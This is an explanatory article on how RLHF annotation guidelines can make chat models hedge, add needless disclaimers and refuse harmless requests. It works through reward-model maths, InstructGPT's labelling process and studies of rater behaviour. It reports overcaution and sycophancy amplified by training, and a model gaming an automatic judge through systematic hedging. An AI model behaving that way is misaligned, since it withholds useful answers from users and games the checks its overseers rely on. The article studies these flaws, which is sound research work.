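# Annotation guidelines as a source of flaws that raters were told to reward

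## How do written instructions to raters shape a model's answers?

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that a language model developer gives its raters, the people it pays to compare, score or write model answers. Developers used the raters' work in a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to turn text predictors into chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Assistants trained this way picked up noticeable habits, such as expressing doubt about plain facts, refusing harmless requests, adding needless warnings and using stock formats.

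A rater who correctly applies an instruction to prefer cautious answers helps to produce an over-cautious model. This kind of flaw is a guideline fault, because it comes from the instruction itself. It differs from rater error, where the label departs from the instructions, and from a guideline gap, where the instructions leave the point to the rater's judgment.

### From the guideline to the trained model

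*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the now standard procedure, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT, a model from early 2022 that preceded ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gave them detailed written instructions for each task. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked answers that models had produced to some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the imitating model on 31,000 prompts without human labels, pushing it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

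Suppose a guideline tells raters to prefer, between two otherwise equal answers, the one with a disclaimer (a warning or caveat added to the answer). How would this instruction affect the answers users see?

Written instructions shape a model's answers through the raters who apply them. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (February 2023) describes this process for ChatGPT, whose raters the company called reviewers. OpenAI did not write detailed instructions for every input because it could not predict them all. It outlined a few categories, which reviewers used to rate possible outputs for a range of example inputs. Some guidance was specific, such as an instruction not to complete requests for illegal content, while some was more general, such as advice to avoid taking a position on controversial topics. OpenAI met with the reviewers weekly to answer questions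 and clarify the guidance. An instruction's effect widened in two stages, as reviewers applied a category to examples the guidelines did not list and the model then generalised from their ratings to user inputs that no reviewer had seen.

This arrangement looks like what Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls extension. Raters answer as the designers would, because the designers lack the time to judge every case. In the other two roles Coyne describes, raters supply independent evidence about some fact or hold some authority of their own as representatives of the public. Under extension, the designers may overrule any rater and can check raters against their own reference labels. A label that follows the guideline therefore counts as correct, even if the resulting model is tiresome. These checks would also tend to remove raters who resist a bad instruction.

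To train InstructGPT's reward model, contractors each ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Training adjusted the model until it tended to give the preferred answer in a pair the higher score. The comparison data contain the answers and their order, but not the guideline or the raters' reasons. If disclaimers helped answers win, the reward model can learn to reward disclaimers, but it won't learn why raters were told to prefer them (perhaps the rule was meant for medical questions) unless the pattern of wins and losses happens to reveal the reason.

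Written instructions also shape a model's answers through demonstrations, which are answers that raters write for the model to imitate. If the instructions ask for disclaimers, the training text will contain them. A model that imitates these examples well adds disclaimers about as often as the raters did, whereas a model trained to maximize a reward may add far more than the raters wrote or preferred. Demonstrations still affect the later reward training, which starts from the model they produced.

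### How a mild preference becomes a fixed habit

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, exp is the exponential function, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number z into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Suppose two answers differ only in one feature, and let b be the difference in reward that the feature makes. If raters choose the answer with the feature in a share p of such pairs, then b = ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

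The last training step includes a brake. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and they measure the drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A positive number β (beta) sets the price of drift, so a small β permits a lot of it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state the exact solution to this trade-off:

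π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula x is the prompt and y an answer, π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, and π(y | x) is the same probability for the trained model. The term r(x, y) is the answer's reward, and Z(x) is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take two answers that differ only in the disclaimer and divide one probability by the other. Z(x) cancels, as does the reward for everything the answers share, which leaves

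odds after training = odds before training × exp(b / β)

The odds of a feature are the share of answers that have it divided by the share that lack it. (Strictly, the step from one pair to all answers requires that answers with and without the feature have the same spread of reward in other respects.)

In this invented example, raters follow the disclaimer instruction loosely and prefer the answer with a disclaimer 62% of the time, other things equal, which makes b about 0.5. The starting model adds a disclaimer to 5% of its answers. In the second column, the starting rate is 20% because raters also wrote disclaimers into their demonstrations.

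| β | Odds multiplied by | Final rate, from 5% | Final rate, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 39% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 89% | 97% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of a disclaimer by the raters' odds of preferring one, 62 to 38. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by that ratio raised to the tenth power. A preference that a rater would hardly notice then leads the model to add a disclaimer to nearly nine answers in ten, even though no rater has mislabelled anything.

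The usual checks wouldn't catch this preference either. Two raters who each independently prefer the disclaimer 62% of the time agree on such a pair about 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Overall agreement among the InstructGPT contractors was only 72.6%, so ordinary disagreement could mask the preference. The more faithfully raters apply the line about disclaimers, the worse the habit gets, while random errors weaken it slightly. If one label in ten were flipped at random, the preference would fall to about 60%, and the final rate at β = 0.1 would drop from 89% to just under 75%.

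*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues that independent errors centred on a stable preference tend to average out as labels accumulate, while a persistent shift in one direction survives into the reward model. The paper proposes strain on raters as a source of such a shift, but this is a hypothesis, and nobody has measured the size of the effect in real systems. The statistical argument also applies to a shared instruction, because every rater on the project reads the same text.

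The value of β has no meaning on its own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) restates the known result that multiplying all rewards by a constant is equivalent to dividing β by that constant. Only the ratio b/β matters, so a β of 0.1 at one company may be a gentler setting than 0.2 at another.

The best test so far of how closely real systems follow the formula concerns a different habit, sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that under the same idealised training, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentially weighted reward across the starting model's answers. They then took prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of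 the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. To apply pressure towards higher reward, they drew several answers from a model and kept the highest-scoring one. With more draws, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

So the drift follows the direction of the reward, as the theory requires. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, and real training has neither. Their analysis also has two implications for people who write guidelines. First, a feature that the starting model almost never produces gains little. In the invented example, a starting rate of 0.01% would reach only about 1.5% at β = 0.1. Second, a feature that raters prefer in most pairs may still not become more common, because under light training pressure the direction depends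 on the average of the log-odds. If raters mildly favoured the disclaimer in nine pairs out of ten but rejected it 99.5% of the time in the tenth, the average would fall just below zero. A firmly worded exception can therefore cancel a mild general rule, at least where the two apply to answers to the same prompt.

The text of the instructions matters even without a separate reward model or human raters. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the chat model directly on the comparisons and is designed to reach the same optimum as training with a reward model. A developer can also give a written rubric to a language model and have it do the comparing.

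### Why the origin of a flaw matters

RLHF worked better than some people expected. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, the simplest plan for alignment is to have people evaluate a model's actions and train the model to get high ratings, but the older worry was that simple versions would run into difficulties because consequences are hard to evaluate. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an early RLHF researcher recalls thinking it reasonably likely that the method would not really work, then seeing it work "pretty well" on Atari games and later on summaries.

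Some argue that RLHF worked because the models were weaker than the people who judged them, so raters could tell good answers from bad ones and reward the good ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues write that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise the model, and they expect people to supervise superhuman models only weakly. A talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, gives the example of a model that writes an entire code base, where subtle bugs could escape any human reader. *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) is more optimistic and argues that judging outcomes is probably easy in general. Part of its evidence is that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the models they score.

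Visible flaws seem to count against the explanation that weak models were easy to judge. Raters need no expertise to spot a pointless warning on a recipe, so if judging was easy, such warnings should have disappeared first.

Warnings in a model's answers are weaker evidence that people misjudge even simple answers if the raters saw the warnings and had been told to reward them. In that case the raters correctly applied the standard they were given, the reward model learned it, and training produced answers that met it. The warnings are then evidence about the people who chose the standard. A warning that raters overlooked, or liked despite their instructions, is no weaker as evidence of misjudgment.

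This defence is only partial. Guideline writers were also looking at weak models, and if they asked for something they turned out not to want, then being able to judge single answers easily was not enough to get a good model. This could happen as in the invented example, where a rater compares a handful of answers at a time and a disclaimer on one of them looks reasonable. Nobody at that stage sees a disclaimer on 89% of answers, because the model that writes them does not exist yet. Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations, with some from models that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Developers can collect fresh comparisons on the newer model, but raters who still have the old instruction will go on rewarding the feature.

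Better screening and training of raters should reduce rater error. They would make a fault in the guidelines worse, because raters who make fewer random mistakes follow the faulty instruction more consistently.

OpenAI said in its February 2023 post that its guidelines told reviewers not to favour any political group, and that any biases that emerged anyway were "bugs, not features". That is a sensible rule for behaviour that departs from the guidelines, but it doesn't cover behaviour that the guidelines requested and users then experienced as a flaw. OpenAI also conceded that ChatGPT sometimes refused when it should not and sometimes failed to refuse when it should, but did not say which of these errors came from the instructions.

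### What developers have published

Sorting flaws by origin requires the instructions given to raters, and few are public. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the documentation of six model families from five companies and found only one case, InstructGPT, in which the developer had shared the actual guidelines as a document. The table combines that survey with OpenAI's publications.

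| Developer | Document | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | InstructGPT labelling instructions, 2022 | Full text of the final version |
| Anthropic | Instructions for comparing answers on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2022 | Excerpts and screenshots |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT reviewer guidelines, July 2022 | Excerpt on political and controversial topics |
| Meta | Llama 2 guidelines, 2023 | Main rules, in the model's technical paper |
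| Alibaba | Qwen 2.5 labelling criteria | Summary: six criteria with a short paragraph each |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, from May 2024 | Full text, as a statement of intended behaviour |

The excerpt from the ChatGPT guidelines, the rest of which stayed private, shows how concrete a production guideline could be. According to Fortune (2023), a section on "culture war" topics says the model may provide an argument for using more fossil fuels. For genocide or terrorist attacks, it should describe the arguments of historical people and movements without making any in its own voice. OpenAI updated the document in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch, in response to what it had learned.

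The last row, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), needs care. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and the company intended it as a guideline for researchers and raters. When the first draft came out, OpenAI had not yet used it in that form, although parts of it drew on documentation from earlier RLHF work. It is good evidence of what OpenAI wanted in 2024 and indirect evidence of what raters had read before. Interconnects welcomed it in *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* because it helps distinguish intended behaviour from side effects. OpenAI has revised it since, and TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* reports one revision that let ChatGPT engage with more controversial topics. Anthropic's counterpart is its "constitution", a set of principles that the company trains its models against, as *SpecEval* (2025) describes.

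Public statements of how developers want their models to behave have become easier to find, but rater instructions have become scarcer. In a survey of developers' reports, Chalkidis found detailed accounts of the rating process only in the early work on GPT, Claude and Llama, and little or nothing in later reports. Google's documentation for Gemini and Gemma discloses little more than the fact that human raters supplied preferences. The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic reports in the survey do not explain how the companies use human comparisons, or whether they still do. For most recent models, an outsider can compare the model's behaviour with a public description of what the developer wanted, but not with the instructions that raters were given.

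## How can a fault in the instructions be told from an error by the rater?

Suppose a chat model warns people about hot water whenever they ask how to boil an egg. This behavior could have arisen in four ways, and the table gives one invented label for each. In every row, a rater compares two answers to "How long should I boil an egg?" Both give the right time, and one adds that hot water can burn.

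| Origin | Rule on warnings | What the rater does |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline fault | Prefer the answer that mentions safety | Picks the warning, as instructed |
| Rater error | Mark down warnings the user does not need | Picks the warning anyway, because the longer answer looks more careful |
| Gap in the guideline | None | Picks the warning, because she finds it considerate |
| Effect of later training | Mark down warnings the user does not need | Picks the plain answer, but the trained model adds the warning all the same |

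Later training means everything that happens after the rater submits the label. The reward model may apply a sensible rule about chest pain to questions about eggs, or the developer may add a separate round of safety training. This is the only row in which the labels favor the response without the warning, so an investigator should first count how often raters preferred the response with the warning in pairs that differ mainly in a warning. If they usually preferred the other response, neither the raters nor their instructions for that kind of question produced the habit.

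The origins can also combine. In the earlier invented example, the rule created a mild preference for disclaimers and training amplified it into a habit. That still counts as a guideline fault, because without the rule training would have had no preference to amplify.

Four tests help to separate the origins. In clean cases they should come out like this:

| Test | Guideline fault | Rater error | Gap | Later training |
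|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text, read literally, favour the warning? | Yes | No | No rule either way | No |
| Do the guideline's authors pick the warning too? | Yes, if they follow their own text | No | They may differ | No |
| Do the labels change when the text changes and the raters stay? | Yes | Hardly | Yes, once a rule fills the gap | The labels never favoured it |
| Does the flaw remain without the careless labels? | Yes, and it may grow | It fades | Yes, if raters share a taste | Yes |

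### Reading the text

The easiest test is to read the guideline as a newcomer would and see which answer it favours. This works only with the version the raters used. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling InstructGPT's training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The published instructions are those for the evaluations. It would therefore be a mistake to blame a timid habit of InstructGPT on the published order of priorities, which did not govern the training labels.

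Literal reading also works better on definite rules than on broad aims. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) offer a systematic way to do it, which is to check, for each pair of answers, which one each principle in a list favours on its own. If at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other, the first answer is correct under the list. If no principle favours either answer, the list has a gap. If two principles favour different answers, the rater has to weigh them, so her label is neither clearly correct nor clearly an error.

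Buyl and colleagues tried this on two public sets of safety comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. Where the principles agreed, human raters chose against them in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4% of Peking University's.

Those percentages do not measure rater error, because the raters had not worked from the 21 principles. The principles came from a separate project, Collective Constitutional AI, and GPT-4o judged which answer each one favoured. Coyne recounts that Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The company did not filter them by agreement, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. With instructions that loose, a rater could get little wrong, so most odd preferences in the data would count as gaps in the instructions.

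### Why agreement cannot clear a guideline

Developers often check raters by how often they agree with one another, and a high figure is reassuring about the raters. It tells us nothing about the rule. Suppose each rater follows a rule on warnings 95% of the time, independently of the others. Two raters then agree on such a pair with probability

0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%

The level of agreement is the same whether the rule tells raters to prefer needless warnings or to reject them, because reversing the rule only swaps the two terms in the calculation. Agreement measures how firmly raters hold a common standard, whether that standard is good or bad. Raters would also agree if they all happened to share a taste on a point the guideline doesn't cover.

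If every pair were equally hard and InstructGPT's contractors chose independently, the 72.6% agreement already given would mean that each picked the more popular answer about 84% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same vendors, gave them no screening test and kept their labels out of the training data. Members of this group agreed with each other slightly more often, 77.3% of the time. The team then split its labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on.

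So the raters largely shared the preferences in that data, which makes isolated rater error a poor explanation for InstructGPT's habits. The shared standard could have come from the instructions or from tastes the contractors already had.

In a voluntary, anonymous survey of the roughly 40 contractors, all 19 who replied agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do, 11 of them strongly. Clear instructions are less likely to be misread, so if anything this result points to a fault in the instructions rather than an error by the raters. But the question was about the task as a whole, and a rater can find a task clear without having a rule about warnings. Contractors who were confused may also have been less likely to reply.

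A better check is to have the people who wrote the guideline label the same pairs. If they reject the warnings that raters chose, either the raters misread the guideline or its writers never wrote down what they wanted, and rereading it should show which. If the writers also choose the warnings, rater error is unlikely.

OpenAI had the data for such a comparison. When it screened candidate raters for InstructGPT, it compared their rankings with its researchers' and set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summaries, a narrower task, researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, give or take 4 points. A contractor who differs from a researcher on a quarter of pairs may therefore be doing about as well as another researcher would.

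An overall percentage like this can't show who likes warnings. The team would have to count separately the pairs whose answers differed in their warnings. The raters' later agreement with OpenAI's researchers also partly reflects hiring, because OpenAI chose people who already ranked answers much as its researchers did.

### Changing the text

An experiment gives the most direct evidence. The experimenter changes the instructions, keeps the same raters or assigns them at random, and checks whether the results change.

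In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 existing language-understanding benchmarks, most of them sets of questions written by crowdworkers. For each benchmark, they looked for the most common word pattern in the examples given in the instructions. On average, that pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and in about 60% of what the crowdworkers then wrote. For Quoref, a reading-comprehension benchmark, about 36% of the examples and about 59% of the collected questions began with "What is the name".

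The questions could resemble the examples in the instructions because of their subject matter. People who write questions about the duration of events will often begin with "how long", whatever the instructions contain. To test this, the researchers asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for each of two tasks, from instructions with or without examples.

| Pattern | With examples | Without examples |
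|---|---|---|
| "How long" (questions about duration) | 68% | 38% |
| "What is the name" (Quoref task) | 32% | 8% |

The right-hand column is a rough estimate of how common the pattern is without examples, and the difference between the columns is what the examples added. With examples, the participants also wrote more uniform questions, using 4 patterns for the first task and 5 for the second, compared with 10 and 9 without them. Ten people is a tiny sample, but the differences are large and in the same direction for both tasks.

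Participants here wrote questions and did not judge answers, so the nearest parallel in chat training is writing demonstrations. The finding suggests that a sample answer with a disclaimer could lead writers to include disclaimers in their demonstrations even if no rule mentioned them.

Parmar and colleagues also show how evaluation can miss such a fault. The test questions came from the same instructions, and about 62% of them also had the pattern. The smaller models in the study scored about 7% lower on the questions without it, a weakness that the overall score partly hid. A developer runs the same risk when raters judge the finished model under the guideline that shaped its training data.

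Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, ran a randomised test of comparisons that changed only the question on the screen. Subjects compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid, where each move lost a point, a coin added one and the goal added 50. The researchers asked a control group "Which path do you prefer?". They asked a second group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", intending them to count the points collected along the route. They asked a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?", intending them to judge the route against the best possible play.

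With nine people in each group, the questions about immediate outcomes and decision-making both moved choices in the intended direction, but only the first had a statistically significant effect, which was small (p < 0.05). The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and asked a new group of ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?". They wanted people to consider both the points collected and where the vehicle ended up. The only significant shift was towards judging the quality of the decisions, which was not what they had intended.

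That last result matters most for guidelines because the wording changed people's labels in a way its writers had not intended. However, the task was to choose between routes on a grid, which is very different from choosing between chat answers, and the wording was a one-line question rather than a guideline of several pages.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, tested a setting closer to chat. The same annotators labelled three similar subsets of preference data under different conditions. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels raised the reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had annotation guidelines and notes on each task, such as how objective or controversial it was, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, which let them consult search engines and other language models.

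The guidelines were introduced together with the notes, so nobody can tell how much of the 1.1 came from the guidelines. A higher score doesn't show which features the annotators came to like more or less. The larger increase came with the tools, which suggests that many of the weaker labels came from annotators who couldn't check the answers, and that better guidelines alone would not have helped them much.

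A cleaner test of a chat guideline could copy its design from image labelling. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, a 2022 study, compared how five labelling providers annotated the same medical images under a minimal text, a longer text, and a longer text with pictures. Each annotator saw only one version. The providers received the shortest version first and waited at least ten days before the next, and the organisers answered no questions about the content of the instructions. These precautions kept knowledge of one version from affecting work under another. A chat developer would also want answer pairs that differ only in the suspected feature. Anthropic once changed what it told raters about evasive answers, but it changed its training method in the same project, which makes the effect of the new instructions hard to isolate.

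### Removing careless labels

If careless raters caused a flaw, deleting their labels should shrink it, but those raters are hard to identify. One common sign of carelessness is self-contradiction, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They used two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people gave scores on a 100-point scale. They counted two scores by the same person as inconsistent if the material was nearly the same and the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of this inconsistency. Removing everyone who gave inconsistent scores would leave few raters.

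Much of the inconsistency in ratings doesn't look like carelessness. PRISM found 44 cases in which someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. It attributed 57% of these to content that gives raters no basis for a preference. One person scored a plain exchange of hellos at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Another 32% involved answers that a reasonable person could judge in more than one way. One rater gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Only 9% suggested confusion about the task or inattentive reading. The researchers did the classification themselves and the numbers are small, but the Kanye West case looks more like a gap in the instructions than an error by the rater. A sentence on whether to reward neutrality about public figures might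 have settled how to score the reply.

Removing inconsistent raters also shifts the ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. A model trained on the filtered data would probably be more cautious. This fits the idea that careful raters can strengthen the effect of a cautious standard, although the consistent raters may simply have had firmer views of their own. The researchers acknowledge that it is still unknown whether such filtering improves the reward model.

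Consistency checks also miss a rater who misreads the guideline the same way every time. If a guideline uses "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive and a rater takes it to mean informative, her labels will be consistent and she will pass. To find the error, someone has to ask her how she understands the word, or compare how different groups of raters use it. So a flaw that remains after cleaning could still be a rater error, if many raters misread the guideline in the same way.

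Training a reward model can also remove scattered slips, since independent errors tend to average out. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. These models went against the agreed principles in about 22% of cases, compared with 28.9% for the human labels, a drop of only about a quarter. Reward models make their own mistakes, but the small drop suggests that many of the raters' departures from the principles followed a pattern, as one would expect from people who had their own standards and no detailed rules.

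### When raters interpret every rule

A sceptic could argue that there is no distinction between a bad rule and a bad rater, because someone has to interpret every rule and the developer chooses who. OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT selected people who were good at spotting potentially harmful answers. The company then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. If one of these raters prefers an answer with a needless warning, and the instructions don't cover the point, it is hard to tell whether the preference is her own or the one OpenAI hired her for.

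The grid experiments support much of this. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught subjects to apply a particular standard, using worked examples and feedback, choices moved clearly towards it for both standards tested (ten people per group, p < 0.01). Rewording the question had less effect. Choices also shifted when the researchers displayed a score beside each route without telling subjects to use it. Written instructions may be one of the weaker ways for a developer to tell raters what it wants.

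"Instructions" should therefore include the training, the corrections and the answers given in the chat room. If the developer notices a misreading and doesn't correct it, it becomes the rule in practice. Outsiders see at most the written guidelines, so they will mistake some faults in the instructions for rater errors or for gaps in the guidelines.

Even when rules need interpretation, the two kinds of fault can be told apart by asking what would have removed the flaw. The instructions were at fault if changing them would have removed it with the same raters, and the raters were at fault if other raters would have avoided it under the same instructions. Sometimes either change would have worked, and then the blame is shared. The crowdworkers whom Parmar and colleagues studied are a hard case because nobody had told them to begin their questions with "how long", so they weren't applying a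 rule. Yet in the experiment the pattern was far rarer when the instructions had no examples, and that is enough to blame the instructions.

Faults in the instructions are also easier to tell from rater errors for some instructions than for others. Buyl and colleagues borrow the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between rules, which either apply or don't, and principles, which have weight and compete with one another. "Do not offer financial advice" is a rule. A rater who rewards a stock tip has broken it, but one who marks down a harmless remark about savings accounts may have followed it correctly, in which case the fault is in the rule. "Be harmless" is a principle, and several labels can be defensible under it.

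Developers can trace the reasons behind labels more easily if they ask raters about one rule at a time. Coyne describes a 2022 DeepMind project in which annotators judged whether an answer violated particular rules, including rules against threatening statements and financial advice. If an evasive answer about savings accounts beats a useful one in such data, developers can see which rule the useful one lost on. They could not see this from a single overall preference between the two answers.

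## Were raters told to reward hedging?

Hedging means expressing doubt or offering several possible answers. It helps when a question is open, but it is a flaw when one answer is clearly right. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained the model, suspected that it did so partly "because we instruct labelers to reward epistemic humility", which means being willing to admit the limits of one's knowledge.

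### OpenAI's explanation

Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a question about what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. InstructGPT's answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately, because it depended on the weight of the cannonball, the material of the pumpkin, the distance between them and other factors. The answer then listed several possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They chose the question to illustrate the flaw but did not select the answer from several attempts.

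The InstructGPT paper suggests that, because of the instruction, raters may have tended to reward answers that hedged, and that the reward model learned this preference. The paper gives no figure for how often InstructGPT hedged. The form contractors used to mark each answer had boxes for made-up facts, harmful advice and moral judgments, but none for needless hedging, so the team could not look up the rate in its labels.

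Even a very slight preference for hedging among raters could have made the model hedge much more. The team set β, the penalty for drift in the formula given earlier, at 0.02. Suppose raters preferred the hedging answer in 52.5% of otherwise equal pairs. Under the idealised formula, training would then multiply the odds of hedging by about 150. This is only a rough guide, because the formula leaves out the ordinary text on which the team also kept training InstructGPT.

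Ouyang and colleagues believed that adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that bring out a flaw and raters label the results, could dramatically reduce the hedging. They did not propose rewriting the instruction. Their remedy works only if raters mark the pumpkin answer down. If raters would have done so, their standard was sound, and the hedging arose in later training because the reward model overgeneralized that standard. If the instruction would have led them to prefer the pumpkin answer, the guidelines were at fault, and new labels would have made the hedging worse.

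### What the published instructions say

The wording of the humility instruction would help decide between these possibilities, but the excerpt printed with the paper does not mention epistemic humility. That excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluations. The paper's code repository, OpenAI's *InstructGPT* (2022), links to a longer document for the same evaluations. Even if that document contains a humility rule, it can't show what raters read when they labelled the training data.

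The table applies each known instruction to a choice between the pumpkin answer and a plain reply that the pumpkin would probably explode.

| Instruction | Used for | Answer it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reward epistemic humility | Training, by the team's account (wording unpublished) | The hedge |
| Put helpfulness to the user first | Training | The plain reply |
| Put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases | Final evaluations | Possibly the hedge |
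| Prefer a much more helpful answer if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes are low | Final evaluations | The plain reply |
| Mark down overly long or rambling answers | Final evaluations | The plain reply |

The entry is "possibly the hedge" because a prediction about the pumpkin can turn out to be false, while a list of everything that might happen almost can't. A rater who puts truthfulness first may therefore see the hedge as safer. Training put helpfulness first, which should have discouraged the hedge. Either the humility instruction must have been strong enough to overcome this, or raters must have seen humility as part of being helpful.

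In its evaluation instructions, OpenAI tells raters that if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the answer should refute the premise rather than hedge with "It's not totally clear." This covers only questions with false premises, so it wouldn't settle the pumpkin case. It does show that someone at OpenAI had thought about misplaced doubt by the time of the final evaluations. But the company revised its instructions throughout the project, and it may have added the Clinton example after raters labeled the training data.

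InstructGPT broke this rule in another of the paper's examples. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that there was "no clear answer" and described several theories. Ouyang and colleagues classed this as a different mistake, accepting a false premise, and attributed it to a shortage of false-premise prompts in the training data. But the reply has the same form as the pumpkin answer. Raters who applied the Clinton rule would have marked such replies down, so this one is some evidence that the rule either wasn't in force during training or rarely applied.

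### Explanations that OpenAI did not rule out

OpenAI never tested its explanation. A natural ablation would have been to collect labels again without the humility instruction, train a second model on them and count the hedges in both models' answers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the effect of different instructions on labels and on the model needed more study. The claim therefore rests on the judgment of people who knew the instructions, the raters and the model well.

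At least three other explanations fit the same behaviour. One is that raters chose hedged answers because the alternatives were bad. GPT-3, without the extra training, answered the pumpkin question by claiming that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. A rater should prefer InstructGPT's hedged answer to that one under almost any instructions. Most of the answers that raters compared came from models better than GPT-3, but those models also made things up. If confident answers were often wrong, a reward model could learn to favour hedging even if raters cared only about accuracy.

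Alternatively, the habit may have spread from prompts where it was appropriate. OpenAI labelled about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, and another 11% asked for brainstorming. Offering several possibilities is a good response to many of these. A reward model that overgeneralized from these prompts would also reward a list of possibilities about a pumpkin, even if raters had labelled every prompt sensibly.

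Hedging can also pay off when there is no human rater. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training models to caption images, in which an automatic judge compares the visual claims in different captions. The researchers worried that a model could game the judge by hedging systematically, for instance by writing "X or Y" about things in the picture. They therefore multiplied the reward by

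exp(−c · max(0, n_amb − n_free))

where n_amb is the number of ambiguous phrases in the caption, n_free is the number it may contain without penalty, and c sets the severity. Longer captions get a larger free allowance, so that the penalty falls on systematic hedging and spares occasional doubt. The researchers added this as a safeguard, so it is evidence of an incentive they took seriously and says little about how often models give in to it. InstructGPT's raters could have created a similar incentive, since their form had a box for made-up facts and none for excessive doubt.

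### Do raters like doubt?

The best evidence suggests that raters tend to dislike doubtful answers. If they already liked them, the humility instruction might have made little difference. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm 100% certain", in four public sets of comparisons. Two came from OpenAI (one on summaries and one from its WebGPT project), one from Anthropic, and one was synthetic.

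| Expression | In chosen texts | In rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text, so these figures imply that about 47% of the texts expressing doubt and about 48% of those expressing certainty won their comparisons. Both differences are small but statistically significant. In Zhou and colleagues' pairwise comparisons of the categories, texts expressing doubt won 8% less often than those expressing certainty and 9% less often than plain ones. They concluded that raters are biased against doubt but do not favor certainty.

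The bias looks much larger in a reward model trained on those datasets. Zhou and colleagues had it score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, answers that began with an expression of certainty 0.82, and answers that began with an expression of doubt −1.86. The score fell more from plain to confident answers than from confident to doubtful ones, so part of the penalty may be for any extra phrase before the answer.

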